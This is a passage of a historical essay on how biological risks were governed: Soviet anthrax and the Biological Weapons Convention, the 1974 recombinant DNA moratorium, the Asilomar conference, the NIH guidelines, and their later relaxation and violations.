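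The team then worked out where the patients had been in the first week of April. It had home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 patients, and placed 60 of these in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Nine of the 66 lived and regularly worked outside the affected part of the city, but five of those nine had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday, 2 April.

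Weather records also pointed to Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day. It did so on no other day between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness on 4 April, and only rarely in the rest of the month. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 that Monday.

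The study settled where the anthrax came from, but did not establish that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Russian officers said that the compound had been developing a vaccine, which the treaty allows. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that defensive research could explain. American weapons experts thought this absurdly low and argued that pounds must have escaped. Even with a map of the victims, outsiders could still argue about the purpose of the work.

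People who had worked in the programme supplied much of the missing evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large offensive programme. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Wampler and Blanton report later accounts from people in the programme that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent. After the accident, the Soviet Union set up another plant in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. No peaceful purpose could justify that quantity, but American officials did not see the plant until 1995.

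Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that the outbreak had come from a military accident. He repeated this publicly in May. By his account, the head of the KGB had asked for the Sverdlovsk facilities to be scrapped after the outbreak, but the military moved the work to another region. In April 1992 he issued a decree promising that Russia would comply with the treaty.

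In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, contradicted the admission and denied that the site had caused the outbreak. He acknowledged that a workshop there had built copies of American biological bombs, but said this was to learn how to assess an attack. The excuse could be true. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and American officials also called that work defensive.

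### The search for a way to check

Members of the convention had been trying to repair it since the 1980s. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their permitted work. A group of experts studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and a special conference in 1994 set up talks on a legally binding agreement. By 2001 negotiators had a draft protocol that would have required members to declare certain facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. A new international organization would have overseen these measures.

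The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

The objection about cheats is partly right, because a laboratory can clean up before visitors arrive. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors with far greater powers than the protocol offered took four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. But visits can reveal a lot without proving a breach. When British and American experts toured Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw equipment that their hosts struggled to explain. At the end of that year, Alibek joined a Soviet tour of former American weapons sites. The Soviet programme had by then run for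 nearly twenty years on the assumption that the Americans had lied about stopping theirs. Alibek later said that he had found no sign of an offensive programme and that the trip convinced him the Americans had told the truth.

Formal talks on verification did not resume for two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group whose mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). The group's chair circulated a first full draft of its decisions in 2025. That September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system.

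Progress since then has been slow. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, describes the August 2026 meeting in Geneva. On the first day, delegates refused to confirm several paragraphs that they had accepted informally. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. Members also disagreed about issues other than inspection, including sanctions and limits on biotechnology exports. Poorer countries want easier access to the technology, while exporters want to decide for themselves what might help someone build a weapon.

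By the end of August the delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, including parts accepted only informally, but nobody is bound by any paragraph until everyone accepts the whole. On verification, the draft would set up another working group to discuss possible arrangements, but it would not provide for inspections. The current group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

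### How much the ban achieved

The Soviet programme is the strongest evidence that the convention failed. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, violated it for nearly two decades with a programme far larger than the one the United States had abandoned. The violation came to light through an accident, two defectors and the fall of the Soviet government, rather than through any procedure in the treaty. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

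The convention arguably succeeded in part. CBW Events points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people had feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, 189 states have joined. No government now admits to having the weapons or wanting them. The ban also forced the Soviet Union to disguise its laboratories and defend a false story about meat for more than a decade, and kept it from openly threatening anyone with weapons it denied having.

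It is hard to say how much of the wider restraint the treaty caused. Before the treaty existed, Nixon's advisers had decided that biological weapons were of little use to the United States. Other governments may have reached the same conclusion about their own, in which case they would have held back without a ban. The treaty probably mattered most to governments with a mild interest in the weapons, because it made an open programme disreputable and gave officials who opposed one a legal argument. It had much less effect on governments that wanted the weapons enough to lie about them.

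## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the rules that replaced it

While governments were negotiating the biological weapons treaty, a few biologists began to worry that a peaceful experiment might accidentally create a dangerous germ. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. In the spring of 1971 his laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus. Biologists call such a combination of DNA from different organisms recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, was also interested in whether the virus's DNA would reproduce inside *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

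SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine. The several million people who received that vaccine showed no sign of extra cancers, but nobody had studied them thoroughly. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg on 28 June and objected to putting the genes of a tumour virus into a bacterium that grows in people (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists, and that autumn he postponed putting the virus's DNA into *E. coli*.

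Berg could restrain only his own laboratory, but Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, the US medical research agency, was trying to restrain others. He had found hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus that could reproduce on their own, and he wanted to share them only with people who would acknowledge the hazard and take precautions. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now directed Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH later adopted Lewis's idea that scientists should sign a memorandum of understanding before receiving such viruses, but a number of researchers did not keep to it.

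Recombinant DNA soon became much easier to make. In 1972 researchers in California found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any DNA cut with the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used EcoRI to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and the combined ring made *E. coli* resistant to both.

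Boyer described this in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private scientific meeting in New Hampshire. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. They also agreed to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* that September.

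### What the Berg letter asked

The Academy gave the job to Berg, who met a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg was "really shocked" that other scientists had been requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. The group decided to ask colleagues to stop without waiting for a conference.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to join them in a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. They also urged caution about a third.

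| Experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| Type 1: making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to form toxins, where those strains do not already have it; or combining resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature | Defer |
| Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus | Defer |
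| Joining animal DNA to a plasmid or to the DNA of a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) | Weigh carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in some tumour viruses |

The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The second condition allowed the research to resume before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

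The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who were among those best able to do the experiments. Cohen had not been at the MIT meeting. When he learned that no plasmid specialist had attended either, he threatened to write his own letter, and Berg then invited him to sign. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, insisted that the document should not look like a private letter to colleagues, so the group became an official Academy committee. Berg's appeal therefore had the kind of backing that Szilard's lacked in 1939. Some Europeans still suspected that the Americans would keep exploring the technique while everyone else waited.

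The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, but compliance was probably good. The moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments that few laboratories could perform, and scientists could expect a decision within months because a conference had been promised. Some risked their funding as well as their colleagues' disapproval, since the French research agency applied similar limits when it reviewed grants that summer.

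Some scientists disagreed with the limits. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped his type 1 experiments and sent hundreds of scientists a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who studied intestinal infections in London, thought the moratorium letter pompous. *Nature* had also left a word out of its version, so the letter appeared to forbid work he had been doing for years.

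### How the Asilomar conference reached agreement

The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the coast of California. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. Berg made the final choice of whom to invite, and nobody attended on behalf of an organization. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States, including 35 scientists from Europe. Five participants were Soviet scientists. Sixteen reporters came on condition that they file nothing until the conference ended, and a few lawyers came to speak.

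David Baltimore, a biologist at MIT, opened the meeting by explaining that the hazards mattered more than the benefits or the science. He also reminded the audience that there was nobody else to turn to if it could not agree. The organizers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda.

Three working groups brought proposals, and each proposal upset someone. The group on plasmids and bacteriophages had written a long, cautious classification of experiments. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled germs capable of causing epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium without such detailed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

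The group on animal viruses wrote two pages. All but one of its members thought most of the research could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses. The exception, Lewis, wanted scientists to wait for safer carriers. A day later the whole group endorsed using both weakened organisms and secure laboratories when putting viral or animal DNA into bacteria. The third group, on DNA from animals and other complex organisms, put random fragments of such DNA in its highest hazard class. This dismayed researchers who would have to compete for the few laboratories secure enough for the work.

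Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, gave the participants a way to resolve their dispute. He led a session on biological containment, which means using bacteria, plasmids or viruses that cannot survive outside the laboratory. The more familiar physical containment relies on cabinets, filters and closed rooms. If scientists could weaken the organism, an escape would matter less, and they could do more experiments without building the most elaborate facilities. Specialists in the bacteriophage lambda worked late that night and had designed a safer version on paper by morning.

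The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the public, through government, would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained how courts might hold them liable for injuries, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, the talks made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The organizing committee spent the night drafting a statement.

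The next morning the participants had until noon to discuss it. Berg preferred to avoid formal votes, but Brenner proposed a show of hands on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority supported it. They argued much longer about which precautions each experiment needed. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the whole provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Anderson voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The scientists clearly wanted to resume work with precautions, but the final vote is weaker evidence that they agreed on the details.

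The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on two principles. Scientists should plan containment as part of the experiment, and the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement recommends four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. It also recommends that scientists still defer three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

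Matching precautions to risk allowed people who disagreed about the danger to agree on a procedure, but they still did not know how large the risk was. Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", so they recommended starting with stronger protection and adjusting it as knowledge improved.

The day after the conference ended, the new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The moratorium had been voluntary, but these laboratories now had to follow the rules as a condition of their funding.

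### The NIH guidelines of June 1976

The committee spent its first year turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which NIH released on 23 June 1976 after a public review of the draft. The guidelines combined P levels, which described physical containment, with EK levels, which described biological containment in *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that scientists had grown since the 1920s.

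| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice at an open laboratory bench |
| P2 | Limited entry, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| P3 | A controlled area where air flows inwards, with gloves and safety cabinets for handling the organisms |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, changes of clothing, showers on leaving, and treatment of all air and waste |
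| EK1 | Standard K-12 bacteria with existing plasmids or bacteriophages |
| EK2 | Weakened versions, with no more than a 1 in 100 million chance that the inserted DNA would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose safety further tests, including tests in animals, had confirmed |

In a shotgun experiment, a laboratory cut up all of an animal's DNA, put random pieces into *E. coli* and searched the bacteria for a useful gene. Nobody knew in advance what each piece contained, and one might include a hidden virus. For rat DNA, the guidelines required P3 and EK2. For DNA from monkeys or other primates, whose viruses seemed more likely to infect people, they required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, so a laboratory could make up for a less secure building with a better-tested organism. DNA from most frog or fish tissues needed only P2 with EK2.

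A rough calculation shows why the rules called for both kinds of barrier. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria. If each had a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving with its inserted DNA, spilling that millilitre would leave about ten survivors. A P3 laboratory's precautions should keep most spills inside the room, so harm would require both barriers to fail and the inserted DNA to be dangerous.

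The rat experiment also shows that the rules that followed the moratorium restricted some research more than the moratorium had. The Berg letter had asked scientists only to weigh such an experiment carefully. Under the Asilomar statement, they needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened organism with demonstrably little ability to grow outside it. Suitable organisms were still under development, so scientists who had been free to proceed during the moratorium now had to wait for safer bacteria. In the preface to his later memoir, Fredrickson pointed out that the rules also made it harder to find out how large the risks were, because they restricted the experiments needed to do so.

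NIH forbade some experiments at any level of containment. Scientists could not:

- clone DNA from the more dangerous classes of germs or from certain tumour viruses
- deliberately clone genes for potent toxins
- make plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
- release organisms containing recombinant DNA into the environment
- give microbes resistance to a drug when they were not known to acquire it naturally and it might make the drug less useful in medicine

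They also needed special permission to grow more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products.

The scientist in charge of an experiment proposed its containment levels and trained the staff. A biohazards committee at the university checked that the laboratory met the physical standard. NIH's reviewers examined the proposed levels when they considered the grant, and the agency certified weakened organisms as EK2 or EK3. Several bodies therefore reviewed an experiment before it began, but colleagues at the scientist's own institution did most of the daily checking.

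A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later served on the NIH committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this worked because the federal government paid for most of the research. He acknowledges good theoretical reasons not to let one agency both fund and oversee a field, but thinks the committee's public meetings and published records helped the arrangement succeed.

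The sanction could not affect a company that took no federal money. The guidelines also lacked a clear process for revising them, which soon became a problem. Even so, Beeckman and Rüdelsheim (2020) note in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* that many later regulations on genetically modified organisms used the guidelines as a starting point.

### Cambridge writes its own rules

The people who lived near the laboratories had played almost no part in this. In the spring of 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned to use $500,000 from NIH to convert two rooms into a P3 laboratory. In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, Leber (2025) traces the plan to the molecular biologist Mark Ptashne. Some of his Harvard colleagues objected, notably the biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate.

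Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who already disliked Harvard's tax privileges, read about the laboratory in a local newspaper. After talking to Hubbard and Wald, he proposed a public hearing, which the city council held on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. Biologists spoke on both sides and answered pointed questions from the councillors. Berg and Watson wrote to Vellucci because they feared he would forbid the research entirely. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted for a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments and set up a citizen committee to assess the local risks. The moratorium lasted about half a year.

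The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had nine members. An opinion article in Observer (2026) lists a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor among them. Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science who later wrote a history of the dispute, also served on the board. Over five months the board questioned experts for and against the research. In January 1977 it recommended allowing Ptashne's laboratory, and the city turned the board's recommendations into an ordinance.

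Cambridge's ordinance was the first law in the United States to regulate recombinant DNA research. It largely followed the NIH guidelines, but added some precautions and created a city committee to monitor how laboratories applied the rules. Because it was a law, it bound everyone in the city, including companies without federal grants. Disputes in San Diego, Princeton, Berkeley and elsewhere also led to local rules.

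Harvard never used the laboratory for P3 experiments. By the time it was ready, NIH had relaxed its rules and Ptashne could work in an ordinary laboratory. Many biotechnology companies later moved into Cambridge, and Observer argues that they came because the rules there were clear. Predictable rules may well have helped, but the companies also had Harvard and MIT nearby and vacant industrial land to build on. Leber thinks historians have made the episode sound more revolutionary than it was. Many of them relied on an unusually thorough archive of it at MIT, and reviewers of Krimsky's history complained of bias because he had sat on the board.

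### Congress fails to pass a law

A national law could have filled the same gap. Senator Edward Kennedy brought the subject to Congress, which debated more than a dozen bills between 1976 and 1978. Kennedy's 1977 bill would have created a separate federal commission to regulate the research, while a rival bill from Representative Paul Rogers would have left regulation to the health department. Legislators also disagreed about whether cities such as Cambridge could keep rules stricter than the federal ones. Biologists feared that allowing this would leave them with different requirements in every town.

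None of the bills became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and as estimates of the danger fell, Congress had less reason to settle its disagreements. The NIH guidelines remained the national system, so compliance was voluntary for companies without federal funding.

### Who decided what the question was

Critics of Asilomar have long argued that the scientists chose a question they could answer themselves. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, made this argument in an open letter during the conference. The group wrote that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone, and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had more say. The organizers handed out copies of the letter, but the participants did not formally discuss it.

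Susan Wright, a historian who was active in the same group, later developed the argument in *Molecular Politics*. She argued that once the organizers had defined the danger as accidental escape from a laboratory, containment seemed to be the solution and molecular biologists the people to design it. Questions about weapons, commercial control and altering human beings would have required other experts and probably other decision-makers. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, scholars of science and democracy, have extended the criticism to Asilomar's reputation as a model. AI researchers invoked that reputation by meeting at the same place in 2017. Jasanoff and Hurlbut object to letting scientists decide which risks are real and when the public needs to discuss them, with the law responding afterward.

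There is good evidence that the organizers worried about control. In a talk at MIT three months before the conference, Baltimore said, "We're stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest." The lawyers' warnings made the participants more eager to agree among themselves. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer listed avoiding restrictive legislation as one of the benefits of the scientists' openness.

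Berg replied to the critics that the safety of the experiments was the urgent problem. Laboratories were ready to do them in 1975, whereas altering human genes was still a distant prospect, and he thought such questions could wait until they became more definite. His reply is somewhat persuasive, because a meeting of less than four days barely managed to agree on containment and might have reached no agreement at all if it had also taken up the ethics of human genetics. It is also hard to portray the scientists as merely protecting their freedom, because they had publicized a hazard that nobody had demonstrated and delayed their own research. Walters concedes that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but thinks the caution was reasonable given what was known.

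The reply is weaker on biological weapons, which were not a distant prospect. Governments were already concerned about them, and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme while five of its scientists were in the audience, although a session on weapons would hardly have exposed that programme.

The narrow choice of participants also weakened the discussion of laboratory safety. Anderson complained that only a handful of participants had experience with dangerous germs, and the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky regretted the absence of ecologists. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive in nature, and that molecular biologists would need help from specialists in infection and ecology to find out.

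Krimsky suggested that the organizers could have asked health organizations for nominations, invited papers openly and included groups concerned with the environment and workplace safety. Fredrickson notes that Krimsky admitted the organizers might then have lost control of the issues. Cambridge offers some evidence about that risk. A board of local residents heard both sides for months and allowed the research under nearly the same rules. But the council had asked the board about local hazards, so the case is weak evidence of what would have happened if the public had chosen the question.

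## Recombinant DNA: how the rules were relaxed

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and began to loosen them in December 1978. By about 1982 it had left most recombinant DNA experiments to the scientists' own institutions. Evidence that the work was safer than people had feared, competition from Europe and the commercial value of cloned genes all favored looser rules. That makes it hard to tell how much each contributed, though the order of events gives some clues.

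### Evidence that the experiments were safe

Most of the early experiments used *E. coli* K-12, which survived poorly in the human gut. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease, few of whom had attended Asilomar, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. According to Cook-Deegan, researchers also showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, so a laboratory might only be repeating combinations that already existed.

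Besides an epidemic, scientists worried that bacteria carrying a virus's DNA might infect a single laboratory worker with that virus. To test this, they used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give them tumours. If bacteria could pass on a virus this way, mice should catch polyoma from bacteria carrying its DNA. The Berg letter had asked scientists to defer this type of experiment.

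At NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led a team that put polyoma DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria in a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind. The team fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. In 1979 it reported that live bacteria carrying the DNA in a plasmid had not infected the mice.

The European test came from the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists. In February 1976, its advisory committee on recombinant DNA planned to give mice bacteria containing polyoma DNA. The work took two years, needed approval from Britain's national committee, and involved a cancer institute in London and the government's microbiology laboratory at Porton Down. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, the researchers measured how readily various recombinant molecules containing polyoma DNA infected mouse cells in culture. None was as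 infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were significantly less infective.

These results counted against the fear that joining a virus's DNA to a plasmid would create something worse than the virus. But the tests involved only one virus, and they didn't show what a bacterium might do with a gene for a potent toxin. EMBO's committee had hoped from the start that its test would help loosen the rules. That hope doesn't discredit the result, since the molecules could have turned out to be more infective, but it makes the timing important. The committee discussed the final results in February 1980, more than a year after NIH first revised its rules.

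### Competition with Europe

Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich and sat on EMBO's council, recalled in 1975 that a colleague had accused the Americans of using the moratorium to set up a "closed shop". Weissmann worried that European biologists would fall further behind.

EMBO's advisory committee could not make rules, but many of its members also sat on their national committees. At its first meeting, in February 1976, it proposed that Western Europe outside Britain adopt the guidelines NIH was about to issue, which it described as "the upper limit of stringency necessary". A few days later Weissmann told NIH that the limited evidence did not justify making them any stricter. The journalist Nicholas Wade called EMBO's influence over the American draft a kind of "veto power".

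In November 1977 EMBO's committee asked for much weaker containment, especially for work in K-12, and complained that the American rules on viral DNA were too strict. By December France's main research body had drafted rules along similar lines. The committee and the French authorities also approved a plan by Lennart Philipson, a Swedish virologist on the committee, and Pierre Tiollais of the Pasteur Institute in Paris to clone pieces of DNA from adenovirus, a common respiratory virus, in a P3 laboratory. The United States allowed such experiments only at P4.

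NIH held public hearings on its guidelines on 16 and 17 December. It had the French draft beforehand. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, argued at the hearings that the American rules were too strict. The *New York Times* reported his point that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not begin, because the required laboratories were not yet available.

Tooze also asked for a joint review of the rules on animal viruses. NIH agreed, and he organized a workshop with Rowe and Martin at Ascot, in England, from 27 to 29 January 1978. The virologists there concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and usually less so. Laboratories already handled the viruses under established precautions, so it made little sense to require a P4 laboratory for a fragment of a virus. NIH put the workshop's recommendations, with a few changes,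 into the revised guidelines of December 1978.

EMBO's committee then made the competition argument from the European side, warning that stricter rules than the Americans had would put European biologists "at a disadvantage". It backed looser rules in France and Switzerland and opposed special laws on recombinant DNA in West Germany and Denmark. EMBO had been helping to plan a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg so that Europeans could do the restricted experiments, but the relaxation of the rules soon made it obsolete.

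Competition of this kind can weaken a good rule as easily as a bad one. If foreign scientists may do an experiment at P3, requiring P4 puts a country's own scientists at a disadvantage, but this doesn't show that P3 is safe. The fact that Europe and America relaxed their rules together is therefore weak evidence that the rules were too strict. The Ascot workshop did offer a scientific argument, though virologists who wanted to do such work had an interest in accepting it.

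### The race to clone insulin

In the 1970s, people with diabetes relied on insulin from cattle and pigs. Bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might make human insulin cheaply, and the first group to produce it this way stood to gain prestige, patents and money. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995) describes three main groups competing to do so. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third was Genentech, a company that Herbert Boyer founded with the investor Robert Swanson in 1976.

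The university groups started with messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein, and used an enzyme to turn it back into DNA. They could learn how genes work this way, but the method used natural genetic material, which the NIH guidelines covered. Work on rat insulin could be done in a P3 laboratory, but human insulin in practice required P4, a standard that hardly any laboratories outside military research centres met.

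Genentech paid chemists at the City of Hope medical centre, near Los Angeles, to build the gene from chemicals instead. As of 1976, making an artificial gene had taken 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years, but Keiichi Itakura cut the time to weeks. NIH had turned down a grant application for the group's first project, so the group went ahead with private money. In August 1977 the researchers got bacteria to make somatostatin, a simpler hormone. It was the first human protein produced in bacteria.

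According to Stern, the NIH rules did not apply to Genentech because it was funded by venture capital instead of federal grants, and because the rules did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA. The company could therefore work on human insulin with minimal precautions in a rented warehouse in South San Francisco.

Its rivals had to go abroad. In the summer of 1978 the drug company Eli Lilly sent Axel Ullrich, the UCSF group's main cloner, to its laboratory in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. His materials became contaminated on the way, and the work failed.

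Gilbert took his team to Porton Down, Britain's former germ warfare establishment. In a recorded interview, the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, he recalled flying over with "a laboratory in a kit". The scientists changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and kept gas masks ready in case someone had to sterilize the laboratory. After a month they had no human insulin. *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, Chira's report in Harvard's student newspaper, explained that rat DNA stuck to the team's equipment had mixed with the human material before the trip, so the scientists ended up with the code for rat insulin.

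Chira wrote that Gilbert had gone to Britain because its regulations were less stringent. Gilbert's own account suggests that he went because Porton Down had a P4 laboratory he could use. If so, he was complying with the American standard, unlike Ullrich, who travelled to avoid it. Both trips show how heavily the rules could burden a university group.

Genentech's researchers made human insulin in bacteria on 24 August 1978. The company soon signed an agreement with Lilly, which began selling the insulin in 1983. Regulation clearly helped Genentech, but it may not have decided the race. Contamination ruined both rivals' trips, and Stern thinks Ullrich would have been too late even if his work had succeeded. Stern also emphasizes that Genentech had only one aim, while the university groups were training students and pursuing broader questions.

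Commerce probably contributed to the relaxation mainly by making people think they would lose more by waiting. Cook-Deegan reports that the cloning of the rat insulin and growth hormone genes in 1977 shifted attention from possible risks to obvious benefits. But Genentech's success came seven months after the Ascot workshop, so it can't explain why the virologists there recommended weaker containment.

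Privately funded researchers generally followed the guidelines voluntarily. Genentech and Lilly submitted plans for large-scale production to NIH's advisory committee, which then had to decide whether to meet behind closed doors to protect trade secrets. Voluntary review was an easy way for the companies to reassure the public.

### Violations and penalties

The UCSF group's use of an uncertified plasmid began as a misunderstanding. In January 1977 Boyer called his laboratory from Miami to say that NIH's committee had approved the plasmid, and colleagues there told Ullrich. Ullrich had been in the country for only six months and did not realize that certification was a separate step. The researchers learned of the mistake on 4 February, but until at least 3 March they kept studying the bacteria they had made.

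Rutter informally told NIH's deputy director what had happened. He later said he meant to "convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". UCSF's own safety committee heard rumours from a technician. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently found out only in September, when Wade telephoned about an article he was writing for *Science*. Senate hearings followed, but the university and NIH investigations ended without further action. The plasmid had turned out to be safer than the alternatives, and NIH had certified it in July.

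In 1995 a federal judge in a patent dispute between the University of California and Lilly found that the researchers had knowingly kept using the results of the forbidden work, and had published them as if they came from a certified plasmid. He also found that Goodman had been discussing a deal with Genentech at the time. Goodman's notes of one call included the words "Lay low. Not approved." The judge refused to enforce the university's patent because of this conduct.

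In 1997 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, reversed that part of the decision. It held that a patent examiner would not have cared which plasmid the researchers used or whether they had followed the NIH guidelines. The university still lost, because the patent described the rat gene but also claimed the human one and others. The researchers lost no grants or patent rights because of the breach itself, so scientists in a close race had little formal reason to obey the guidelines.

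Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who thought the dangers were imaginary, fared worse even though he had not broken the containment rules. An environmental group requested his records and found that NIH had no signed agreement covering his experiments. NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months before investigators cleared his laboratory.

After the UCSF case, Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, said that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended totally on the scientific community regulating itself (*DNA Violations*, The Harvard Crimson).

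Martin Cline broke the rules deliberately. In May 1979 he asked his university's human-subjects board to let him treat blood diseases by inserting genes into patients' cells. To avoid a second review under the recombinant DNA guidelines, he promised to cut the DNA into fragments first. Cutting the DNA would have made the treatment less likely to work and arguably more dangerous. Four outside experts judged the experiment premature.

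Cline didn't wait for the board's decision. He treated his two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, after telling them and his collaborators that he would not use recombinant DNA. The board rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy. Rumours among blood specialists reached NIH, and in October 1980 the *Los Angeles Times* published the story. NIH imposed its penalties after an investigation that ended in May 1981. Both patients later benefited from a conventional treatment that was already being tested when he began.

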